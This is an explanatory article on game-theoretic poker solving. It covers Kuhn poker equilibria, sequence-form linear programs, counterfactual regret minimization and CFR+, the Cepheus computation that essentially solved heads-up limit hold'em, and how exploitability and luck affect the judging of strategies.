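In *When to Hold ’Em*, Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela (2021) try to remove psychology from the analysis. Two players each ante a dollar and secretly roll a die. The first player can bet a dollar or go straight to a showdown, and the second player can only call or fold. The first player must write a program for their strategy and show it to the opponent, who then replies perfectly. Betting only with high rolls at best breaks even. Betting with 1, 5 and 6 wins about 5.6 cents per hand, even though the opponent knows that some of the bets are bluffs. In equilibrium, the first player bets with every 5 and 6 and two thirds of the 1s, and wins about 9.3 cents per hand.

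The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved games in which the bet and the ante differ. If the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player always bets the king and sometimes bluffs with the jack. If it is larger, but less than twice the ante, the first player never bets. The first player can choose a freely only when the bet equals the ante, which is also when the second player's advantage is greatest. With an ante of one chip, that advantage is 1/60 for a bet of half a chip, 1/18 for one chip, 1/28 for one and a half, and zero for two.

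*Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) extends von Neumann's game by letting the bettor choose any bet between a minimum and a maximum. The bettor bluffs with the weakest hands whatever the limits are, and gains from a wider range of allowed bets. With one-chip antes, the game is worth 1/9 of a chip to the bettor when every bet must equal the pot, and 1/7 when bets have no limits.

### Where the hand method stops

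Spears solved the game in the same order as above, guessing the form of the strategies, solving the indifference equations, and then verifying that neither player can gain by changing strategy. The guess is the step most likely to go wrong. In the dice game, Parsons and colleagues show that if one wrongly assumes the second player mixes with a 4 instead of a 3, the equations require calling with probability 5/3. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the guess must be wrong, and one can try another.

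Kuhn poker has twelve information sets but only five real decisions, so solving it by hand takes few guesses about which hands mix. Heads-up limit hold'em has hundreds of trillions of decision points, too many for anyone to guess this way. Programs that learn by playing against themselves do not need to make these guesses. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) solves Kuhn poker with such a program in a worked example, which readers can compare with the table above. Because the game's exact solution is known, it is still a standard test for these methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, uses it to compare how quickly three algorithms approach zero exploitability.

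## Computing an equilibrium for the full game

Researchers long doubted that anyone could compute an equilibrium for a game as large as heads-up limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues quote Koller and Pfeffer, who wrote of full-scale poker in 1997 that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so." The main obstacle was memory, and each new method could solve larger games because it needed less memory.

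### How large the game is

A state of the game specifies both players' cards, the shared cards and all the betting so far. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the states in each round by multiplying the number of possible deals by the number of betting situations. On the river there are 55.6 trillion ways to deal two hands and five shared cards, and 5,670 betting situations. Their product is 3.15 × 10¹⁷, almost all of the game's 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states. The opponent can hold any of 990 hands in each river information set, and dividing by 990 gives the 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points from the first section.

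Many of these decision points differ only in suits. For example, an ace and king of spades play the same before the flop as an ace and king of hearts. Merging such hands loses nothing, because they are strategically identical. It cuts the number of starting hands from 1,326 to 169, and the number of card combinations a player can see on the river from 56.2 billion to 2.43 billion. The river reduction is a factor of about 23, close to the 24 ways of renaming four suits. After merging, 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets remain. Most offer two or three actions, so a strategy consists of about 3.59 × 10¹³ probabilities, which would fill 33 tebibytes at one byte each.

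Checkers has more states than heads-up limit hold'em, yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A checkers program can work out a position near the end of the game once and reuse the result. In poker, the value of a position depends on how the opponent plays hands that the player cannot see, including those that would have led to a different position. In the miniature hand from the first section, calling a bet loses two chips on average if the bettor never bluffs, one chip if the bettor bluffs with a third of the jacks, and nothing if the bettor bluffs with all of them. A solver therefore has to treat the whole game together.

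### Linear programs

Von Neumann's table of complete plans leads directly to a method. A linear program finds the largest value of some quantity subject to constraints that are all linear. For the miniature hand, let b be the probability of bluffing with a jack and v the amount the bettor can guarantee. A caller who always folds gives the bettor b chips on average, and one who always calls gives (1 − b)/2. The program is then

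maximize v, subject to b ≥ v and (1 − b)/2 ≥ v.

The answer is b = 1/3 and v = 1/3, as before.

Every finite two-player zero-sum game can be written in this form, with one variable for each complete plan. But a plan picks an action at every information set, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Kuhn poker is easy because one player has 27 plans and the other has 64. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ plans. According to Bowling and colleagues, the method is already impractical with a few dozen decision points.

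The *sequence form* avoids this growth. Romanovskii introduced it in 1962, but it was little known until Koller and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It replaces the probability of each complete plan with a weight for each sequence of a player's own actions. The weight is the product of the player's probabilities of taking those actions.

In Kuhn poker, the first player always checks the queen and then calls a bet with probability a + 1/3. The sequence "check" has weight 1, "check, then call" has weight a + 1/3, and "check, then fold" has weight 2/3 − a. The last two weights add up to the first. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the defining rule that, at every decision, the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there.

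The probability that a hand ends in a particular way is the probability of the deal times one weight for each player. If the opponent's weights are fixed, a player's expected winnings are therefore linear in the player's own weights, and a linear program can find the equilibrium. The program has roughly one variable for each action at each information set, instead of one for each plan.

Gilpin and Sandholm used this method in 2005 to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with one private card per player, two shared cards and 3.94 million information sets after merging symmetric hands. The full limit game is 3.5 million times larger. Efficient linear programming methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, so the full game would need about 12 trillion times as much, far more than hardware improvements were going to provide.

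### Solving a simplified game

Researchers who couldn't solve the full game could still solve a smaller one that resembled it, an approach called *abstraction*. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to group similar situations, approximate an equilibrium of the reduced game, and store the result as a lookup table for use in real play. Billings and colleagues built the first competitive hold'em program this way in 2003, using sequence-form linear programs to solve simplified versions of the limit game.

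Unlike merging suits, grouping hands that are only similar loses information. If a program puts a strong pair and a slightly weaker one in the same group, it must bet, call and fold with the same probabilities for both, even where one should call and the other should fold. The solution is an equilibrium of a game in which neither player can tell the two hands apart. A real opponent can tell them apart, so the break-even guarantee doesn't carry over to the full game.

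By 2012, the largest simplified game that researchers had solved had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets, about 360 times fewer than the real game. In the 2017 version of their article, Bowling and colleagues report how exploitable the resulting strategies were in the real game. The University of Alberta's 2007 competition program could lose 298 mbb/g to a best response, and its 2011 program could lose 106 mbb/g. A 2012 strategy used the same simplified game as the 2011 program, but its algorithm searched that game for the strategy that was least exploitable in the real one. It reached 37 mbb/g. Most of the remaining exploitability came from grouping the hands, and more computing on the same simplified game could not remove that part.

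Grouping hands more finely didn't always reduce exploitability. The 2009 program solved a much more detailed abstraction in separate fragments, a technique with no theoretical guarantee that the combined strategy is sound. The program's exploitability was 441 mbb/g, up from 267 for the research group's 2008 entry.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

The method that finally worked on the full game is based on *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione published in 2007. In CFR, a program plays against itself many times and gradually shifts toward the actions that would have done better.

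*Regret* is how much more a player would have won by always choosing some other action or strategy against the same opposing play. The program keeps a running total of regret for each action at each information set. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) divides each iteration, or round, of the procedure into four steps.

1. Starting from the deal, the program works forward through the game and calculates how likely each state is under the current strategies.
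2. Working backward from the ends of the hands, it calculates what each action is worth on average at each information set.
3. It subtracts the current strategy's average from each action's value and adds the difference to that action's regret total.
4. It sets the next strategy by *regret matching*: each action with a positive total gets a probability proportional to that total, and the others get zero. If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability.

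The output is the average of the strategies over all iterations, weighted by how often each one reaches the decision in question.

In the second step, the program weights each state by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions lead there. The weight is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been trying to reach that state. If the weight included those choices, an information set that the current strategy avoids would have a weight of zero, and the program could never detect that avoiding it was a mistake.

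Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for not having used the best complete plan is at most the sum of the regrets at the individual information sets. A program can therefore keep the total regret small by keeping each of these regrets small, without listing the complete plans. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of information sets rather than to the square of that number.

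### One update with numbers

The only two real decisions in the miniature hand are whether to bluff with a jack and whether to call a bet with the queen. Suppose both players start by choosing each option half the time, and the bettor always bets with a king.

The caller faces a bet from a king with probability 1/2 and from a jack with probability 1/4. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a weighted total of −3/4. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, for −1 + 1/2 = −1/2. The current half-and-half strategy gets the average of the two, −5/8. The regrets are therefore

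- calling: −1/2 − (−5/8) = +1/8
- folding: −3/4 − (−5/8) = −1/8.

Only calling has a positive total, so the caller calls every bet in the second iteration. The bettor's totals are the same, +1/8 for bluffing and −1/8 for checking, so the bettor bluffs with every jack.

Both players overreact in the second iteration. Every bluff gets called and loses two chips, while checking would have lost one. The bettor has a jack half the time, so the regret for checking rises by 1/2 to 3/8, and the regret for bluffing stays at 1/8. Regret matching then gives a bluffing probability of (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4 for the third iteration. The caller breaks even by calling and would have lost a chip per hand by folding, so the regret for folding drops to −9/8.

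Over the first six iterations, the bettor bluffs with probabilities 1/2, 1, 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, and the caller calls with probabilities 1/2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Neither sequence has settled at its equilibrium value, which is 1/3 for bluffing and 2/3 for calling. The strategies keep overshooting these values, but only their averages have to converge.

### Why low regret means near equilibrium

Suppose the two strategies have played each other for many iterations, and let W be the bettor's average result over all of them. As in the discussion of approximate equilibria, let U be the most anyone could win against the caller's average strategy, and let L be the least the bettor's average strategy can win against any caller.

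A fixed strategy earns the same average against a series of opposing strategies as it does against their average. The best fixed strategy for the bettor would therefore have averaged U, so the bettor's regret per iteration is U − W. The caller averaged −W and could have averaged −L, so the caller's regret is W − L. Adding the two gives

(U − W) + (W − L) = U − L.

When the two players' regrets per iteration are added, W cancels and leaves U − L. Exploitability is half of U − L, so it equals the mean of those two regrets. If both shrink toward zero, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. This argument requires a two-player zero-sum game, because otherwise the caller's average payoff would not be −W.

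The six iterations above confirm the formula. The largest regret total is 1/2 for each player, the bettor's for checking and the caller's for folding, so each player's regret per iteration is 1/12 and the two add up to 1/6. Calculating the gap directly gives the same number. The bettor's average strategy bluffs with 7/24 of the jacks, and a caller who always folds holds it to 7/24 of a chip, so L = 7/24. The caller's average strategy calls 11/12 of the bets, and a bettor who never bluffs wins 11/24 of a chip against it, so U = 11/24. The gap, U − L, is 4/24, or 1/6.

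Regret matching keeps a player's total regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of iterations, so regret per iteration falls toward zero. But the formal guarantee is very loose at the scale of hold'em. The bound that Tammelin and colleagues prove for their version of the algorithm multiplies the number of information sets by the range of possible payoffs. For the full game after 1,579 iterations, it comes to roughly 6 × 10¹³ big blinds per hand, although nobody can lose more than 24. The theory shows that the method eventually converges to an equilibrium, but researchers have to measure the result of a particular run to find out how close it has come.

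### What CFR+ changes

Oskari Tammelin proposed a variant called CFR+ in 2014. Its most important change is to the third step, where the program resets every negative regret total to zero after each iteration.

In the miniature hand, folding had a total regret of −9/8 after two iterations. The caller cannot start folding until later gains raise that total above zero, even if the bettor has stopped bluffing. CFR+ resets the total to zero, so folding gets a positive probability as soon as it would have done better than the caller's current strategy. The table shows the probabilities when both methods start from the same point and differ only in the reset.

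| Iteration | CFR: bluffs with jack | CFR: calls with queen | CFR+: bluffs with jack | CFR+: calls with queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 84% | 23% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | 100% | 77% |

Under CFR, the caller keeps calling every bet for three iterations after the bettor stops bluffing, while under CFR+ the caller adjusts immediately. Seven iterations are far too few to show which method ends up closer to equilibrium, and the CFR+ strategies are still fluctuating widely.

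CFR+'s advantage over CFR does appear in longer runs. Tammelin and colleagues tested both on a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, in which each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. CFR first reached an exploitability of 0.001 after 3,539 iterations, and CFR+ after 343. In randomly generated games with 1,000 options per player, CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

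The proven worst-case bound is the same for both methods, so it doesn't explain this advantage. Tammelin and colleagues offer a partial explanation by proving that the reset limits regret even compared with a player who switches actions a few times, whereas ordinary regret matching can do very badly by that standard. This standard is relevant to self-play because the best action keeps changing as the opponent's strategy changes.

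CFR+ differs from earlier practice in three other ways. It gives later iterations more weight in the average, so iteration 100 counts a hundred times as much as iteration 1. It covers the whole game in every iteration, whereas most CFR programs sampled parts of it. It updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy.

Updating the players in turn caused a gap in the original proof. The argument in the previous section needs the same W for both players, but with alternating updates the two players' regrets refer to slightly different pairs of strategies. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm constructed a sequence of strategies in which both players have zero regret but the averages stay far from equilibrium. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid repaired the proof in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) by showing that the leftover term measures how much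 each update improves the first player's result against the opponent's current strategy. Regret matching never makes that result worse, so the term can only tighten the bound. The gap did not affect the published hold'em strategy, whose exploitability was measured directly.

### The Cepheus computation

Even with CFR+, the program had to store two numbers for each action at each information set, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 262 TB. The Alberta team had a cluster of 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk. The data would not fit in the cluster's combined memory of 6.4 TB or on its combined disk space of 200 TB.

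The team compressed the numbers in two stages. First, the program scaled each value and truncated it to a whole number, discarding precision the target didn't require. Second, it sorted the shared cards and private hands, placing similar situations next to each other so that it could predict each value from its neighbors. It then stored only the prediction errors, which are usually small and need little space.

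The rounding had to be tuned. Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven levels of precision on Rhode Island hold'em, and at the four coarsest the program did not reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. Very coarse rounding could end up using more space, because the program needed more iterations and the regret totals kept growing.

Compression shrank the regrets about 13-fold. The team found that the current strategy in CFR+, unlike in CFR, approached equilibrium without averaging. Bowling and colleagues computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the final current strategy. The published 10.9 TB covers only the regrets, while the 262 TB includes the average strategy. For the regrets alone, compression cut about 131 TB to 10.9 TB.

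The team divided the work among 200 computers by splitting the game after the flop betting. The betting can reach the turn in 63 ways, and there are 1,755 different flops if those that differ only in suit names count as one, which makes 110,565 separate subgames. One computer handled the part before the split and sent the other 199 the probabilities of each private hand reaching each subgame. Those computers updated their subgames, reading the data from disk and writing it back in compressed form, and returned the resulting values. Each iteration sent only a few gigabytes over the network, and working from disk slowed the computation by only about 5%.

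The program ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, averaging 61 minutes each. This took about 900 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 900 years. The final exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g, just under the team's target of 1 mbb/g. The 2012 strategy was 38 times as exploitable.

### What "solved" means

Mathematicians and programmers had used the word "solved" mostly for games such as Connect Four and checkers, in which both players see everything. Allis distinguished three levels in a 1994 thesis, as Bowling and colleagues explain:

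- *ultra-weakly solved*: the value of the starting position is known, though perhaps not how to achieve it
- *weakly solved*: a strategy is known for each player that achieves at least that value from the start
- *strongly solved*: such a strategy is known for every legal position.

Kuhn poker meets the second standard. The previous section gave both its value, 1/18 of a chip to the second player, and strategies that guarantee it. The idea of a strong solution doesn't apply to poker, because a position after the deal has no unique value.

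Hold'em also doesn't quite meet the second standard, because nobody knows an exact equilibrium strategy. In checkers the value is a win, a loss or a draw, so a solution either achieves it or doesn't. The value of a poker game is an average that can be any number, and a computed strategy can approach it without reaching it. Bowling and colleagues therefore introduced the phrase "essentially weakly solved" for a strategy whose remaining error is too small to detect in a human lifetime of play, which for hold'em means an exploitability below 1 mbb/g.

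The word "essentially" covers the size of the error, and "weakly" limits the claim to the game from the deal onward.

### How the strategy plays before the flop

Hold'em players had long argued about whether the dealer should ever "limp", meaning call as the first action instead of raising. The usual advice was to raise or fold, because a limp gives up the chance that the opponent folds at once. The computed strategy almost always follows this advice, limping 0.06% of the time overall and no more than 0.5% of the time with any starting hand.

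Cepheus differs from strong human play in its use of the last allowed raise, called a "cap". After the dealer raises and the opponent re-raises, the dealer can cap, and some strong players do so with a wide range of hands. Cepheus almost always calls instead. It caps less than 0.01% of the time with two aces, the best starting hand. It is most likely to cap with a pair of twos, at 0.06%. Frequencies this small may well be remnants of an unfinished computation, since a strategy still 0.986 mbb/g from equilibrium can contain small errors.

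Bowling and colleagues don't explain why the strategy avoids the cap as the dealer, but one plausible reason is to conceal strong hands. If the dealer capped only with the best hands, the opponent would know from then on that the dealer held one of them. Calling with every hand, including aces, reveals much less. The extra bet the dealer gives up by calling is small compared with the larger bets still to come on the turn and river.

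As the non-dealer, the computed strategy defends against the dealer's first raise with many hands that most people fold, even though having to act first on all later rounds makes weak hands harder to play. This is partly because the pot holds 3 bb after the raise and calling costs 1 bb, so if there were no further betting, a call would break even by winning one time in four. The strategy also re-raises with low pairs, such as threes and fours, much more often than people do. Bryce Paradis, a former professional who specialized in the game, helped the researchers compare the strategy with human habits.

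These frequencies describe one near-equilibrium, and others may play the same hands differently, so a dealer who caps with aces isn't necessarily making a mistake. An equilibrium dealer strategy wins at least the value of the seat against every opponent, and that value is at least 87.7 mbb/g. A complete dealer strategy that averages less than that against Cepheus's non-dealer play therefore cannot be part of any equilibrium. If it averages that much or more, its unusual frequencies may be harmless, although it could still lose to a different opponent.

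### Solving methods since 2015

Later versions of CFR mostly change how the program uses past regrets. *Discounted CFR* shrinks the old totals a little each iteration, so the mistakes of early, nearly random play matter less. *Predictive CFR+* uses the latest regret as a forecast of the next one and counts it an extra time when choosing the new strategy. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules and combines them with neural networks, which estimate the regrets instead of storing each one in a table.

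Neural networks use much less memory than a complete table. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) used a network with 98,948 parameters for a simplified hold'em game with over a billion information sets, and also used the full limit game as a benchmark. But the network only approximates the regrets, which adds error. Accepting that error is reasonable in no-limit hold'em, where more than 10¹⁶⁰ states rule out a complete table, but much less so in the limit game, where a complete table exists.

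Some recent methods do not use regret tables. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) trained a network on no-limit hold'em for four days. The network then played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, a strong program that plays from a precomputed strategy. It won 13.5 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about even. This result is little guide to the network's worst case, because researchers can estimate only a lower bound on exploitability in a game that large.

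The main advance of 2026 is running CFR faster on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. CFR had long been a poor fit for them because each iteration consists of millions of tiny steps that depend on one another. Kim and Sandholm rewrote the algorithm as operations on matrices, which GPUs handle well. On seven test games, their program was up to 3,413 times faster than the C++ version of CFR in the OpenSpiel research library. That comparison overstates the gain, since OpenSpiel's code favors readability over speed. Li and Huang report that a well-optimized program on ordinary processors was still faster than Kim and Sandholm's.

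Li and Huang's program works out a game's structure once, then repeats a fixed sequence of operations on changing numbers. It ran 30 to 80 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's on the same GPU. One iteration on a late stage of a no-limit hand, with 83,040 information sets, took 0.4 milliseconds. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a solver built for speed during play. On a small river situation, it reached about one-seventh the exploitability of an earlier open-source solver in the same time.

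These programs speed up solving games that fit in memory, but the full limit game does not fit. Li and Huang's program uses about 570 bytes for each point in the game tree. At that rate, the full game would need about 180 million terabytes, or about 8 million after merging suits. Kim and Sandholm say their method doesn't necessarily make larger games solvable but could be added to Cepheus's design, in which each computer works on its own subgames. Nobody appears to have published a run that combines the two.

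The 2015 computation therefore remains the reference solution. Li and Huang still cited it as the essential solution of the game in September 2026, and no faster or more exact one seems to have replaced it. The Computer Poker Research Group's *CFR+* page provides the source code that produced Cepheus under an open license, so anyone with a large enough cluster could repeat the computation or run it for longer.

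## Judging a strategy by its exploitability and its results

Researchers calculated Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g without having it play a hand. Most claims about poker strategies rest instead on results, such as a program winning a competition or a player being ahead after some number of hands. A strategy with serious weaknesses can still have excellent results, and luck distorts results for far longer than most players expect.

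### Computing a best response

Finding a best response is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because the opponent's strategy stays fixed. The Cepheus computation adjusted two strategies to each other 1,579 times. A best response takes one pass through the game for each seat, as Johanson and colleagues describe.

1. Starting from the deal, the program works forward and keeps track of how likely the opponent is to arrive at each point with each possible hand.
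2. Where the play ends, it multiplies those probabilities by the payoffs and adds up the products. This gives the value of that ending for each hand the player could hold.
3. It then works backward. Where the opponent acts or new cards come, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the player acts, it keeps the most valuable action for each hand.

Working backward to the start of the hand gives the best response's average result. The exploitability is the average of the results for the two seats. The best response never needs to randomize, because a fixed opponent cannot adjust to a predictable player.

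Kuhn poker is small enough to follow the procedure by hand. Suppose the second player uses the equilibrium strategy but never bluffs with the jack, and the first player holds the queen. The first player's last decision is whether to call a bet after checking. Only a king bets, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one, and the best response is to fold. The earlier decision is whether to check or bet. Checking wins one chip from the jack and loses one to the king, an average of 0. Betting wins one from the jack and loses two to the king, an average of −1/2. The best response is therefore to check the queen and fold to a bet.

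As worked out earlier, the best response to an opponent who never bluffs averages 1/18 of a chip per hand over all three cards. That is 1/9 of a chip better than the game value, so if the second player plays the other seat perfectly, their exploitability is half of that, 1/18 of a chip.

### The 2011 speed-up

One pass through hold'em would still have taken too long. Johanson and colleagues estimated that it would take ten years at three billion states per second, using an earlier and larger count of the game's states. With the later count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states, it would take more than three years. Johanson's team made the calculation practical with four changes.

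1. **Treating all private hands together.** The opponent can't see the player's cards, so the opponent's probabilities are the same whichever hand the player holds. The older method looked them up again for each of up to 1,326 hands. The new one follows only what both players can see, the betting and the shared cards, and looks them up once. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
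2. **Faster showdowns.** Once all five shared cards are out, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, which makes over a million pairs to compare. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and moves up the list, keeping running totals of how likely the opponent is to hold something weaker or stronger. This runs 7.7 times faster.
3. **Merging suits.** Treating situations that differ only in suit names as one makes the calculation 21.5 times smaller.
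4. **Dividing the work.** Seven betting sequences lead to 1,755 different flops, and there are two seats, so the game splits into 24,570 independent parts of about four and a half minutes each.

The running totals in the second change need a correction, because the opponent can't hold a card that the player holds. The program subtracts the hands containing the player's first card and those containing the second. That removes the hand made of both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. This gives exactly the same answer as comparing every pair of hands.

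The whole calculation takes one processor 76 days, or 72 processors just over a day. The first three factors multiply to about 18,000, so without them the same processor would need roughly 3,800 years.

The result doesn't depend on luck, because the program adds up every possible deal instead of sampling some. As an outside check, the program's figure for how much an opponent can win from a player who always raises was compared with one that a member of the Two Plus Two poker forum had worked out in 2007, and the two were the same.

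Calculating exploitability requires the complete strategy, with a probability for every action with every hand. Nobody can write that down for a human player, so a person's exploitability remains unknown. The calculation is also impractical for some programs, such as the Alberta group's PsOpti4 from 2003, which takes too long to make each decision.

### Small losses, large weaknesses

Bowling and colleagues compared exploitability with match results by listing the exploitability of the Alberta group's older programs and having Cepheus play a long match against each. These programs included Hyperborean, the group's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition; Polaris, which played against professionals; and CFR-BR, the 2012 strategy with an exploitability of 37 mbb/g.

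| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | unknown | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

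Hyperborean 2009 lost only 19 mbb/g to Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent, but a best response would have won 441 mbb/g against it. It did at least as well against Cepheus as Polaris 2008 did, even though it was nearly twice as exploitable. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 lost about the same amount to Cepheus, though Hyperborean 2011 is almost three times as exploitable as CFR-BR.

Cepheus doesn't adjust its play to take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses, so it profits from a mistake only if its usual strategy happens to punish it. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who never bets gains nothing from an opponent who would fold a king to a bet. A best response, by contrast, is designed to exploit such mistakes.

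A match gives only a lower bound on a strategy's exploitability. If an opponent wins 22 mbb/g from a strategy, that strategy's exploitability is at least 22 mbb/g and could be far higher.

Matches between imperfect programs are also a poor guide to exploitability. Rockhopper won a 2010 competition event with an exploitability of 300 mbb/g. It beat three rivals by 3, 7 and 9 mbb/g, and their exploitabilities were 135, 237 and 399. The most exploitable of the three, PULPO, won the other event, which rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its author had accepted higher exploitability in return for bigger wins against weak programs. Davis (2015) reports extensive evidence that exploitability can be a poor predictor of one-on-one results.

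Exploitability measures how much an opponent with perfect knowledge of a strategy could win against it. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without that knowledge could win the full 135 mbb/g even from the best program they had measured. A highly exploitable strategy may do very well for years against opponents who never find its weaknesses, but only low exploitability justifies calling a strategy "unexploitable".

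Exploitability also has to be measured in the real game. Solvers usually report how close they are to equilibrium in the simplified game they solved, which can be misleading. Johanson and colleagues found that long runs kept improving a strategy in its simplified game while its exploitability in the full game slowly rose. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) gives a more extreme example from no-limit hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes. One program's simplified game had only two sizes, a pot-sized bet and all-in. An opponent limited to the same two could win at most 90 mbb per hand from it, while one free to choose other sizes won about 2,400 mbb per hand.

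### When an exact calculation is impossible

No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact best response, so researchers look for opponents that win as much as possible against the strategy being tested. Lisý and Bowling's method, *local best response*, tracks how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, given the bets so far. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if both players checked and called for the rest of the hand. Because this is a legal strategy, its winnings can't exceed those of a true best response.

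In the 2016 competition, the top three no-limit programs finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other. Local best response won more than 3,180 mbb per hand from each of the two entries that were made available. Those two programs would have lost 750 mbb per hand by folding every hand.

The competition order didn't indicate exploitability either. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1, and *DeepStack* (2017) notes that the two were statistically indistinguishable head to head, but Act1 was about 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable by this measure.

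A lower bound on exploitability can prove a strategy bad but not good. Against the program with two bet sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb per hand when limited to those sizes, although a true best response under the same limit wins 90. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) replaces the simple rule with a program trained to find a counter-strategy. This method matched the exact figures for every simple strategy tested except always calling. A claim that a no-limit strategy is unexploitable because a search found no weakness is much weaker than the claim Bowling and colleagues made for the limit game.

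Researchers still prefer to calculate exploitability exactly where possible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses because testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit one opponent's unusual flaws.

### How long luck hides an edge

Most players will never see an exploitability figure for themselves or their opponents, so they can judge play only by its results. The result of one hand of heads-up limit hold'em has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 5 bb. The standard deviation ranged from 4.2 to 6.0 bb in the twenty sessions that professionals played against Polaris, according to figures in Johanson's thesis.

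Luck partly cancels over many hands. The total after n hands has a standard deviation of 5 × √n bb, so the average per hand has one of 5/√n. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true average. For 100,000 hands the margin is

1.96 × 5 / √100,000 = 0.031 bb, or 31 mbb/g.

Playing 100,000 hands takes 500 hours at 200 hands an hour. Only PsOpti4 lost to Cepheus by more than this margin, so a match of that length would usually have been too short to show that Cepheus was better than any of the others. For the results in the table, Cepheus played two million hands against each program except the slow PsOpti4, which played 40,000. Bowling and colleagues also used a method of dealing that reduces luck.

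The next table gives the chance that the better player is behind. Its edges include 87 mbb/g, which Cepheus won from the strongest fifth of its human visitors, and 22 mbb/g, which it won from Polaris 2008.

| Hands | 95% margin (mbb/g) | Chance of being behind with an edge of 87 mbb/g | Chance of being behind with an edge of 22 mbb/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±980 | 43% | 48% |
| 1,000 | ±310 | 29% | 44% |
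| 10,000 | ±98 | 4% | 33% |
| 100,000 | ±31 | almost 0 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | ±10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For example, a player with an edge of 87 mbb/g expects to be 87 bb ahead after 1,000 hands. If the standard deviation is 5 bb per hand, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √1,000 = 158 bb. The player finishes behind if the total falls more than 87/158 = 0.55 standard deviations below the expected profit, which happens 29% of the time. After 10,000 hands, the expected profit is 870 bb and the standard deviation is 500 bb, so the total must fall more than 1.74 standard deviations below the expected profit, which happens 4% of the time.

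Proving an edge takes more hands than getting ahead. With an edge of 87 mbb/g, the expected result equals the 95% margin after about 12,700 hands, and even then the player has only an even chance of a result outside the margin. Halving the edge quadruples the number of hands, so an edge of 50 mbb/g, the professional's target, takes about 38,000 hands, and an edge of 22 mbb/g takes about 200,000.

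### The lifetime of play

The same arithmetic explains why Bowling and colleagues chose 1 mbb/g as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved. They imagined an opponent who plays the exact best response without a mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

In one lifetime out of 20, the opponent's average result would be at least 1.64 standard deviations below its true value. Over this many hands, 1.64 standard deviations is

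1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 = 0.00105 bb, or 1.05 mbb/g.

If a strategy's exploitability is below about 1 mbb/g, even an opponent who exploits it perfectly has more than a one-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime of about 60 million hands behind. The opponent's winnings would then not be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the strategy has any flaw. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/g, so such an opponent would expect to win about 60,000 bb, with a standard deviation of about 39,000 bb. Cepheus would finish ahead about 6% of the time.

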